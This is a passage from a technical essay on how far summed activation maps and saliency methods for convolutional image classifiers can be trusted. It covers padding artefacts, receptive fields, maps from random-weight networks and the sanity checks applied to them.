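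Another answer is to retrain the network. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures with half of the patches missing, and its predictions became much steadier under deletion. But the retrained network may rely on different parts of the picture, so the result is no longer about the original network. Vision transformers allow a neater solution, because they can leave the deleted patches out of the input. Jain and colleagues found that deletion then clearly separated a transformer's own explanation from a random one. A convolutional network can't leave patches out, because its filters need a value at every pixel.

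Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes much less computation. In one example, a network changes its diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumor is still visible. They leave the network unchanged and train a linear layer on its logits $z$, so that $Wz + b$ for a masked picture gives the same class as the complete picture. The correction reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining. Their image tests used a transformer, so the correction may work less well on convolutional networks.

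I expect such a correction to remove a general pull towards "healthy", since the same linear layer is applied to every picture. But the layer is trained to give the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour itself, so it may also hide some real effects.

A simple precaution for a single overlay is to cover the region in turn with black, grey, a blur and a patch from elsewhere in the picture. If the logit hardly changes with any of them, the region alone probably has little effect. If it falls with only one, that fill is a likely cause. Covering a few other regions of the same size shows how large a drop is normal for that picture.

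### Recent measurements

Recent deletion and insertion results for Grad-CAM range from strong to barely better than chance. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an area under the deletion curve of 0.081 for Grad-CAM, against 0.211 for removing pixels in random order. The area under the insertion curve was 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order. Grad-CAM++ maps were tighter around the fingers but did worse on both tests. For a classifier of plant diseases, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925 for the same two methods, against 0.902 for random order. Adding pixels in random order may have restored the prediction nearly as quickly because the signs of disease were spread over the whole leaf.

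Both studies used 200 pictures and one classifier. Their results suggest that Grad-CAM often finds pixels that matter, though the objection about unnatural pictures also applies to them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a good insertion score depends on the chosen filling and step size. Such a score shows that the highlighted pixels are enough to restore the class score under those conditions.

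The choice of measure can determine which method scores best. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that deletion, insertion, ROAD and a test based on retraining rank the CAM methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that scores higher than leading methods on existing measures.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, examined where such failures come from. They tested Average Drop, the masking measure that Torres and colleagues used for CA-Stream, on a map with a value of 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. The map contains practically no information, but masking with it only darkens the picture, and it scored about as well as real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It scored low on ROAD. This further weakens the case for CA-Stream's pooling.

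Domeniconi and colleagues then compared the measures on artificial pictures of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds. The backgrounds were unrelated to the class, so a network could reach 99% accuracy only by using the shape. Average Drop agreed least with the true location of the evidence, and ROAD did considerably better. ROAD depends only on how the pixels are ranked, so it isn't affected by gamma correction or by the choice between min-max scaling and division by the maximum.

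A more accurate network doesn't necessarily have more faithful maps. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) saved 90 versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt at different stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They measured how well Grad-CAM's values matched the change in the prediction after removing parts of the picture, and found no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three designs. They conclude that VGG-16's explanations are less faithful, but that result comes from CRAFT, a method that factorises the activations into groups, not from Grad-CAM.

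These studies test class-weighted maps, but the same tests could be used on a plain sum. Choe and colleagues' baseline, which marks the same central spot on every picture, would be a fairer comparison than random order, with the removed pixels filled in as in ROAD. If the summed map did no better than the central spot, we could learn little from its bright regions about which pixels the classifier used.

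## A blank image that still produces a pattern

Parts of a summed map can be bright or dark for reasons unrelated to the picture. Near the edges of the grid, a filter covers added zeros as well as activations, so its output depends partly on how close it is to the border. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can leave lines in a map and make a detector miss clearly visible objects.

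The publicly available traffic-light detector under investigation found a small light in one frame of a drive and missed it in the next. The car had moved forward a little between frames, which shifted the light slightly up or down in the picture, but not much else had changed.

### Lines that match nothing in the scene

The detector uses a small classifier called MobileNet to compute its feature maps. It finds small objects using the eleventh convolutional layer, which has 512 channels on a grid of 45 by 80 cells. The researchers averaged the 512 feature maps for each road scene, which gives the summed activation map divided by 512. The averages contained lines that didn't resemble anything in the scenes, and the lines remained after averaging over the whole test set.

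Next they gave the network an input of all zeros. After the first layer, the averaged map was flat, as one would expect from an input with no features. After the second, it was flat except for a frame one cell wide, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. The frame became thicker and more uneven in later layers. By the eighth, it had turned into distinct lines spreading towards the middle.

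### How zeros at the edge spread inwards

A row of eight zero-valued pixels can show how the pattern arises. The first layer multiplies the zeros by its weights, which gives zero, and then adds the filter's bias, a constant. If the bias is 1, every cell gets an activation of 1. The padding makes no difference yet because it is also zero.

The second layer adds zeros at both ends of a row of ones, so the padding no longer matches its surroundings. Suppose the filters in all later layers have weights of 1, 1 and 1 and no bias. An inner cell then adds up three ones, while a cell at the end adds up two ones and a zero:

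| Layer | Activations along the row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| 4 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The affected zone extends one cell further in from each end with every layer, so after four layers only the two middle cells have the value they would have in an endless row. Layers that shrink the grid speed this up, because each cell then covers more pixels.

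Padding can also make an edge brighter. With weights of −1, 1 and 1, the second layer would output 2 at the left end, 0 at the right end and 1 everywhere else, because the padding zero removes a negative term on the left and a positive one on the right. The detector's average filters were lopsided in a similar way, which is why its four borders looked different. Adding up the channels after ReLU doesn't cancel these patterns.

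### Padding that applies on one side only

Alsallakh and colleagues trace the lopsided filters to layers that shrink the grid by moving a filter two cells at a time. Suppose a row has eight cells, with one zero added at each end. A filter three cells wide first covers the left zero and cells 1 and 2, then cells 2 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 to 8. Another step would take it past the end, so it never reaches the right zero. With nine cells, the last position covers cells 8 and 9 and the right zero, so the filter covers each zero once.

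In general, a layer uses its padding evenly if

$$h_{\text{in}} = s\,(h_{\text{out}} - 1) + k - 2p$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the heights of its input and output, $s$ is the step length, $k$ the width of the filter and $p$ the padding on each side. ResNet and MobileNet classifiers shrink the grid five times, and the condition holds at all five layers only if the picture's height and width are one more than a multiple of 32. The usual 224 pixels fail it every time, so the zeros count only at the top and left. During training, the filters therefore encounter zeros on those two sides more often than on the others. In several ResNets, the average filters close to the shrinking layers were clearly asymmetric.

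### Why the detector missed the light

The detector gives each of the 45 × 80 positions a background score and a traffic-light score. With the all-zero input, it correctly classified every position as background, but positions in a band near the top had a higher background score and a much lower traffic-light score than the rest.

In one road scene, a clearly visible traffic light lay in the affected band, and the detector gave it a score of 7%, far below the cutoff for reporting a light. When the researchers shifted the image up or down to move the light out of the band, the score was high. They also made test images, each with one traffic light in a different position, and the detector failed exactly when the light was in the band.

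The layer's activations in the band did affect the output, but the padding and biases alone could produce the pattern. A summed map also wouldn't show that these activations lowered the traffic-light score.

### Changing the padding or the picture size

One fix is mirror padding, which fills the border with copies of the nearest activations instead of zeros. A constant input then gives constant maps in every layer. Switching the trained detector to mirror padding made its scores nearly even across the picture and let it find lights in the former blind spot. The right and bottom edges remained difficult because the picture's size still caused uneven padding.

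Retraining with mirror padding helped further. Average precision, which accounts for both missed lights and false alarms, rose from 80.24% to 83.20% when a box needed a 20% overlap with the true one, and from 49.58% to 57% when it needed 50%.

A different remedy is to choose a picture size that uses the padding evenly. Alsallakh and colleagues added one row and one column of constant pixels to ImageNet photographs, varying the side at random, and retrained five classifiers. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent:

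| Network | 224 × 224 | 225 × 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19 | 68.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93 | 70.27 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30 | 73.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65 | 76.01 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 77.67 |

All five improved, by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points. Training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226-pixel pictures brought no further gain, so the extra pixel itself probably doesn't explain the improvement. The gains are small, though, and call for some caution because differences in training can evidently matter as much as the extra row and column. An appendix to the same paper lists a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels with zero padding at 76.15%, above both figures in the table. The more symmetric filters are better evidence that the new size fixed the uneven padding than the accuracies are.

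Zero padding remains standard partly because it is fast. The alternatives can make training and running a network considerably slower, and one of them, stretching the feature map to fill the border, causes strong artefacts of its own.

### What carries over to VGG-16

The one-sided padding problem mostly doesn't apply to VGG-16. Its pooling layers use 2 by 2 windows without padding, so each grid only needs an even number of rows and columns to meet the condition above. A 224-pixel picture meets it at all five layers (224, 112, 56, 28 and 14). Even a VGG-16 trained on 225-pixel pictures, which violate the condition, had mostly symmetric average filters. Alsallakh and colleagues add in the 2020 preprint of their paper that the picture's size did not affect the accuracy of such networks.

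All thirteen convolutional layers in VGG-16 add zeros, and their filters have biases, so the steps in the single-row example apply. A blank image should produce a frame that is more even on its four sides than the detector's. In the last pooling layer, the frame could cover nearly the whole grid, because 48 of the 49 cells have receptive fields that extend into the padding. The frame's strength depends on the trained weights. The paper's zero-padding maps come from the detector and ResNet-18, so anyone who uses VGG-16 would need to compute one for their own copy.

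Separate evidence suggests that VGG-16's features depend on position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) used a small added network to read position from VGG-16's activations, which worked much less well when VGG-16 had no zero padding. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding encodes more information about absolute position than the other common kinds.

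A frame in the map does not necessarily harm the prediction. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has separate weights for every cell, so it could learn to discount a constant pattern. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) gives an example from a network that makes small pictures larger and sharper. Zero padding was an exceptionally poor estimate of what lay beyond the edge, but the network learned to compensate, and its errors near the edge were about as large as with more accurate padding. Its overall error was slightly higher with zeros, possibly because compensating used some of its capacity.

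The border may matter more when a network labels individual pixels. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports, in a study of skin images, that zero padding changes the features of pixels near the boundary.

### Channels that respond to the border

Some channels seem to specialise in detecting the padding. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched three ImageNet classifiers for filters that behave differently at the border. They recorded each filter's outputs along the four sides and in the interior, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The gap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

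An ordinary edge detector would also stand out in this comparison, because the picture meets the padding in a sharp edge, while most of the interior has no edges. A second comparison therefore used only the highest or lowest outputs from the interior, which are likely to come from real edges, and compared each side with those. A filter had to score above the threshold of 0.5 in both comparisons.

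They found 81 such filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2% of the filters they examined. The count depends heavily on the threshold. ResNet-50 has 193 at a threshold of 0.4. Many of the filters react to only one side, most often the bottom. When the researchers replaced the zeros with reflected activations, the example filters they plotted no longer reacted to the border.

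One ResNet-50 channel was most active in the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 filter doesn't touch the padding. The padding's effect must have reached that row through earlier layers, as in the single-row example. Padding can therefore cause a bright line in a map even some distance from the border.

To test whether these filters affect the network's answer, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave only the 81 ResNet-50 filters reflected padding and added up the probability of each class over the ImageNet validation pictures. The total for "cheetah" rose by 10% and the total for "drum" fell by 9%, so the network seems to have used the border as slight evidence against cheetahs and for drums. Changing 81 other filters, chosen at random, had much less effect on most classes. Still, few predictions changed. Even among the 5,000 pictures whose logits changed most, only 67 got a different prediction.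 The study did not include VGG-16.

### Which pixels influence a cell most

Away from the border, a bright cell is more likely to reflect something in the picture, but not necessarily the pixels beneath it. A cell near the middle of VGG-16's last pooling layer can depend on a 212 by 212 pixel region of the 224 by 224 image, while the overlay highlights only a 32 by 32 square for that cell.

Luo and colleagues measured how much each pixel matters to a single cell by computing the gradient of the cell's activation with respect to that pixel. They call the region with a non-negligible gradient the effective receptive field. The simplest case is a stack of filters whose weights are all 1, with no ReLU. The gradient for a pixel is then the number of routes from that pixel to the cell. With two layers of filters three cells wide, the five pixels in a row have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With three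 layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. As more layers are added, these counts come closer to a bell curve.

For $n$ layers of filters $k$ cells wide, the curve's standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

Six layers of 3-wide filters give a standard deviation of 2 pixels and a theoretical field of 13. With 24 layers, the standard deviation doubles to 4, while the theoretical field grows to 49. So the effective field grows with depth but covers a smaller share of the theoretical field. Networks with random weights behaved much as this formula predicts, even with ReLU.

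The same route count works for VGG-16 if each layer's contribution takes account of $d_l$, the spacing of its inputs in pixels, and if each position in a pooling window is equally likely to hold the maximum:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_l d_l^2\,\frac{k_l^2 - 1}{12} \approx 764$$

This gives a standard deviation of about 28 pixels for a cell in the last pooling layer. Roughly nine tenths of the influence comes from a square 111 pixels wide, about a quarter of the picture. The highlighted 32 by 32 square covers only 2% of the theoretical field but accounts for a little under a fifth of the influence, so most of the influence still comes from outside it. For a corner cell, about half of the total weight falls beyond the edge of the picture.

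These figures are only a rough guide because trained weights are not all equal. Luo and colleagues measured a ResNet trained to label street scenes, whose theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. Training may have widened VGG-16's effective field too. In a network with ReLU, the gradient also depends on the picture, so a striking object 60 pixels away can affect a particular cell more than the plain wall directly beneath it.

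One can therefore reasonably read a bright cell as a response to something in a region about 100 pixels wide around it. To narrow down the location, one can cover the 32 by 32 square and record the cell's sum again, then cover the area around the square instead. Sharma's blurring tests on aircraft suggest that the surroundings will matter too.

### Comparing the map with a blank image and an average

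The map of a blank image and the average map of a few hundred unrelated photographs help show how much of a pattern comes from position in the grid. For VGG-16, the blank image should be a plain picture in the average colour of the training images, so that it is zero after preprocessing. A black picture becomes negative when the program subtracts that colour, so it already differs from the zero padding in the first layer.

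All the maps should be on one scale, because min-max scaling would make even a trivial frame look dramatic. Here is a made-up comparison, in which the photograph has the sums from the earlier 2 by 2 example:

| Cell | Photograph | Blank image | Average of many photographs | Photograph minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
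| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The top left cell is the brightest for this photograph, but it is almost as bright for an average photograph and fairly bright for a blank image. The bottom left cell differs much more from the average for its position. With real maps, it helps to divide each difference by that cell's standard deviation across the photographs, because some positions vary more than others.

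Because VGG-16 uses ReLU and max pooling, a strong response to the picture can replace the border pattern or change how it spreads. Subtracting the blank image's map therefore doesn't isolate the picture's contribution. It would in a network without those operations, where the blank image's sums would be a fixed amount added to every map. The blank map is more useful as a warning about which lines and corners to distrust.

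Subtracting the average map can make a real response to a centred bird look weaker than it is, because most photographs have their subject near the middle. DDT, which finds objects by comparing a set of pictures, doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't remove border patterns because it subtracts each channel's overall average equally from every cell.

Moving the picture can distinguish between the two explanations, as it did for the traffic light. For VGG-16's last pooling layer, a shift of 32 pixels works best because it moves the picture by exactly one cell and keeps the same pixels together in each pooling window. If the bright cell moves with the bird, the layer is probably responding to the bird. If it stays in place, its position in the grid is the more likely cause.

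## A network with random weights

A bright region that moves with the bird doesn't prove that the network has learned to recognise birds, because an untrained network can produce a similar region. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) applied SCDA's steps (add up the channels, keep the cells above the mean, draw a box) to networks with random weights. A random ResNet-50 located objects almost as often as a trained one.

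### Boxes from untrained networks

They used ImageNet photographs and the CUB birds, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 50%. The figures are percentages of correct boxes, and those for random weights are averages over three random starts:

| Map and network | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, ResNet-50 | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
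| Plain sum, vision transformer | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

The plain sum lost only three or four points on ResNet-50. It lost far more on the transformer, so Cao and Wu attribute the effect to convolutional networks in particular. CAM also did much worse, because its class weights were random too.

Other random networks varied a good deal:

| Random network or comparison | ImageNet | Birds |
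|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.6 | 24.8 |
| VGG-16 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| Inception v3 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Box around the whole picture | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| EdgeBox, which proposes boxes from edges | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on true boxes | 58.9 | 96.2 |

On ImageNet, the random VGG-16 beat a box around the whole picture by only two points. On the birds it reached 33.5%, while Wei and colleagues reported 76.79% for SCDA with a trained VGG-16. Any differences in procedure between the two papers are unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points, so training seems to matter a lot for VGG-16's map. The near tie for ResNet-50 may be due as much to the plain sum working poorly in the trained network as to it working well in the random one.

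The comparison also lacks a baseline that places a fixed box in the middle of the picture. Choe and colleagues used a blurred central spot as a baseline, and it scored 48.9% on ImageNet, about the same as the random ResNet-50. They scored boxes differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the random network might do little better than guessing the middle.

### Why objects might stand out

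Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLU is more likely to set smooth regions to zero as the network gets deeper. They tested this by changing the network. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, which has an upper limit, lowered the random ResNet-50's score on the birds from 41.8% to 22.6%, though on ImageNet it fell only from 48.2% to 45.5%. Keeping only the first of the network's five stages lowered the score to 30.5% on the birds and 41.3% on ImageNet. Removing the skip connections or the batch normalisation made little difference.

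These results suggest that the activation function and the depth matter, but Cao and Wu do not report how many zeros occur in objects and backgrounds. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that never outputs exactly zero, scored 51.6% on the birds and 51.0% on ImageNet, both higher than ReLU, which is hard to reconcile with the conjecture.

A short calculation points to a different explanation. If a filter's weights are as likely to be negative as positive and it has no bias, ReLU outputs zero half of the time for any patch that isn't blank, however smooth the patch is. What varies is the strength of the other half. With $C$ filters whose weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected sum over a patch $x$ is

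$$E[S] = \frac{C\,\sigma\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

After preprocessing, the L2 norm $\|x\|$ measures how far the pixels are from the average colour. A striped patch with values 3, −3, 3 and −3 has a norm of 6, three times that of a dull patch with 1, 1, 1 and 1. But a patch of white wall with 3, 3, 3 and 3 also has a norm of 6, so the first layer should respond to it as strongly as to the stripes.

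The same argument applies to each later layer, so without pooling, the summed map of a very wide random network would be little more than a blurred picture of where the photograph differs from the average colour. Max pooling adds some preference for texture, because four different values are less likely to be all zero than four equal ones. Zero padding lowers the norm near the border, which dims the edges of the map and favours objects in the middle. This explanation does not require the network to have learned anything about objects, but it would need testing, because real networks depart from the idealised one.

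Maps from a network with random weights can still be useful. Cao and Wu divided each picture into 16 patches and treated the eight with the highest sums as the object. While training a ResNet-50 without labels, they replaced the other patches with pieces of another picture. After training on 10,000 pictures and then on object detection, the network scored 73.2 on the detection test. It scored 71.6 without swapping and 72.0 when they swapped patches at random, so most of the gain seems to have come from the map.

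### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces weights with random ones and draws the map again. The cascading version of this test randomises the layer that outputs the logits, then also randomises the layers below it one by one, down to the first layer, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

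The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A network can still memorise these labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training pictures, although it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that is the same for both networks can't explain anything about the relationship between pictures and labels.

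They measured similarity in four ways:

- Rank correlation compares the order of the values in two maps.
- Rank correlation of absolute values ignores whether each value counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares averages and variation in small windows.
- The last measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of edge directions.

Guided backpropagation failed the test. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel but discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by the Grad-CAM map, also failed, while ordinary pixel gradients passed.

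The result for integrated gradients, which multiplies the picture by an average of gradients, depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute values stayed similar, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes. Its maps changed with the weights and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. However, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the chart, along with those of the two methods that failed.

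They did not test plain summed maps. A summed map of VGG-16 could change only when the randomisation reached the convolutional layers, since the fully connected layers come after them.

If the map also looks much the same when the weights are random, it can't by itself be evidence of learned features, since a network with random weights hasn't learned any. A trained ResNet-50 has still plainly learned to classify photographs, even if its summed map outlines much the same region as a random one's. The map can also still be useful for finding the bird, as Cao and Wu's swapping experiment suggests.

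### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the earliest objection to the claim that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Responding to an early version of the claim, they attributed the similarity partly to ignoring whether values were positive or negative. The fuller paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports comparisons with and without signs. This objection doesn't apply to a summed map taken after ReLU, because the map has no negative values.

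A second objection is that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a centred digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. They put two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one from a certain group. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

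So guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map for debugging a network must depend on that network. But they worry that almost any method may pass if the task is well chosen, which would make the test too weak for choosing between methods. The same pairs would make a good test for a summed map. If the baboon stayed as bright as the espresso after training, the map would be a poor guide to what the network had learned to use.

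Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. For each pair of windows $A$ and $B$, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the windows' averages, and the second compares how their values vary:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is tiny and the maps count as very different. A method can therefore do well in the test by being noisy. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation found pixels that mattered to the class score better than plain gradients did, although it does worse under randomisation.

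The formula may also explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide, and a map enlarged from a coarse grid barely varies within five pixels. Both variances and the covariance are then close to zero, so the second factor is close to $c/c = 1$ even if the two maps peak in different places. Summed maps would have the same problem if enlarged, so it is better to compare them on their original grid.

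Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. Strong activations in the lower layers tend to stay influential whatever random weights come after them. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

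They demonstrated this with VGG-16 by keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Areas such as a lake and grass had little relevance to the class score before and after the randomisation. These areas were also less relevant when the score was the sum of the activations at layer 12. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape when only the top of the network is random.

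This gives the plain sum some support, since a region that the lower layers don't respond to can't affect any classifier built on them. But with trained weights, the lower layers can respond to a region that doesn't affect the classifier, as in the VGG-16 that ignored its lower rows. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank methods that pass.

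### Repairs and recent use

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two fixes. One averages the maps over noisy copies of each picture to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random.

Researchers still use the original test, often with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder's objections and treats the test as a complementary check. It randomises the last three layers of VGG-16, which would leave a summed map from a pooling layer unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative in practice.

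How much the map changes can depend heavily on which layer is randomised. In an example from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the rank correlation with the original map was about 0.1 after randomising any one of the first three listed layers, but 0.92 after randomising the fourth. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares masks from trained and fully random networks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The selected regions hardly overlapped, with an average intersection over union of 0.042, yet the correlation between the masks was 0.278.

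### Running the test on a summed map

Comparing finished overlays can be misleading because scaling hides differences in the raw sums. Suppose a trained network gives the sums 6, 2, 3 and 1, and the same network with random weights gives 2.6, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.1. Min-max scaling turns both into 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, so their correlation is 1. Before scaling, the highest sum is twice the average in the trained map but only 13% above it in the random one.

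For VGG-16, the test could go as follows:

1. Take about 100 photographs and save the raw sums from the last pooling layer, before any scaling or enlargement.
2. Replace the weights of all thirteen convolutional layers with random ones, set the biases to zero, and save the sums for the same photographs. Repeat this with at least five sets of random weights.
3. For each map, write down the average sum and the ratio of the highest sum to the average.
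4. Calculate the rank correlation between the trained and random maps of each photograph, using the 49 cells.
5. Do the same with the trained map of one photograph and the random map of another.
6. Repeat the test with only the last convolutional layer random, then the last two, and so on.

The scale of the random weights matters in step 3. *LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, reports a significant drop in average saliency after randomisation and takes this as confirmation that its maps rely on learned weights. But smaller weights alone can cause such a drop. Filters in VGG-16's later layers have 4,608 weights each. With a standard deviation of 0.01, which Adebayo and colleagues used for a small network, each of these layers would roughly halve the typical activation. He initialisation, which sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of weights in a filter, keeps it about constant. Even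 with He initialisation, it is safer to compare the ratio of the highest sum to the average than the average alone.

Step 5 shows how much of the similarity comes from centred subjects and dim borders. If the random and trained networks' maps of the same photograph correlate no better than their maps of different photographs, the random network isn't reproducing what is specific to the picture, and the trained map's shape probably depends on learned weights. If they correlate much better, the outline of the bird is not evidence of learning, though a much higher peak in the trained map might be. The photographs most worth examining are those where the two maps disagree, such as one where the random network responds most to a white wall and the trained network responds most to the bird in front of it.
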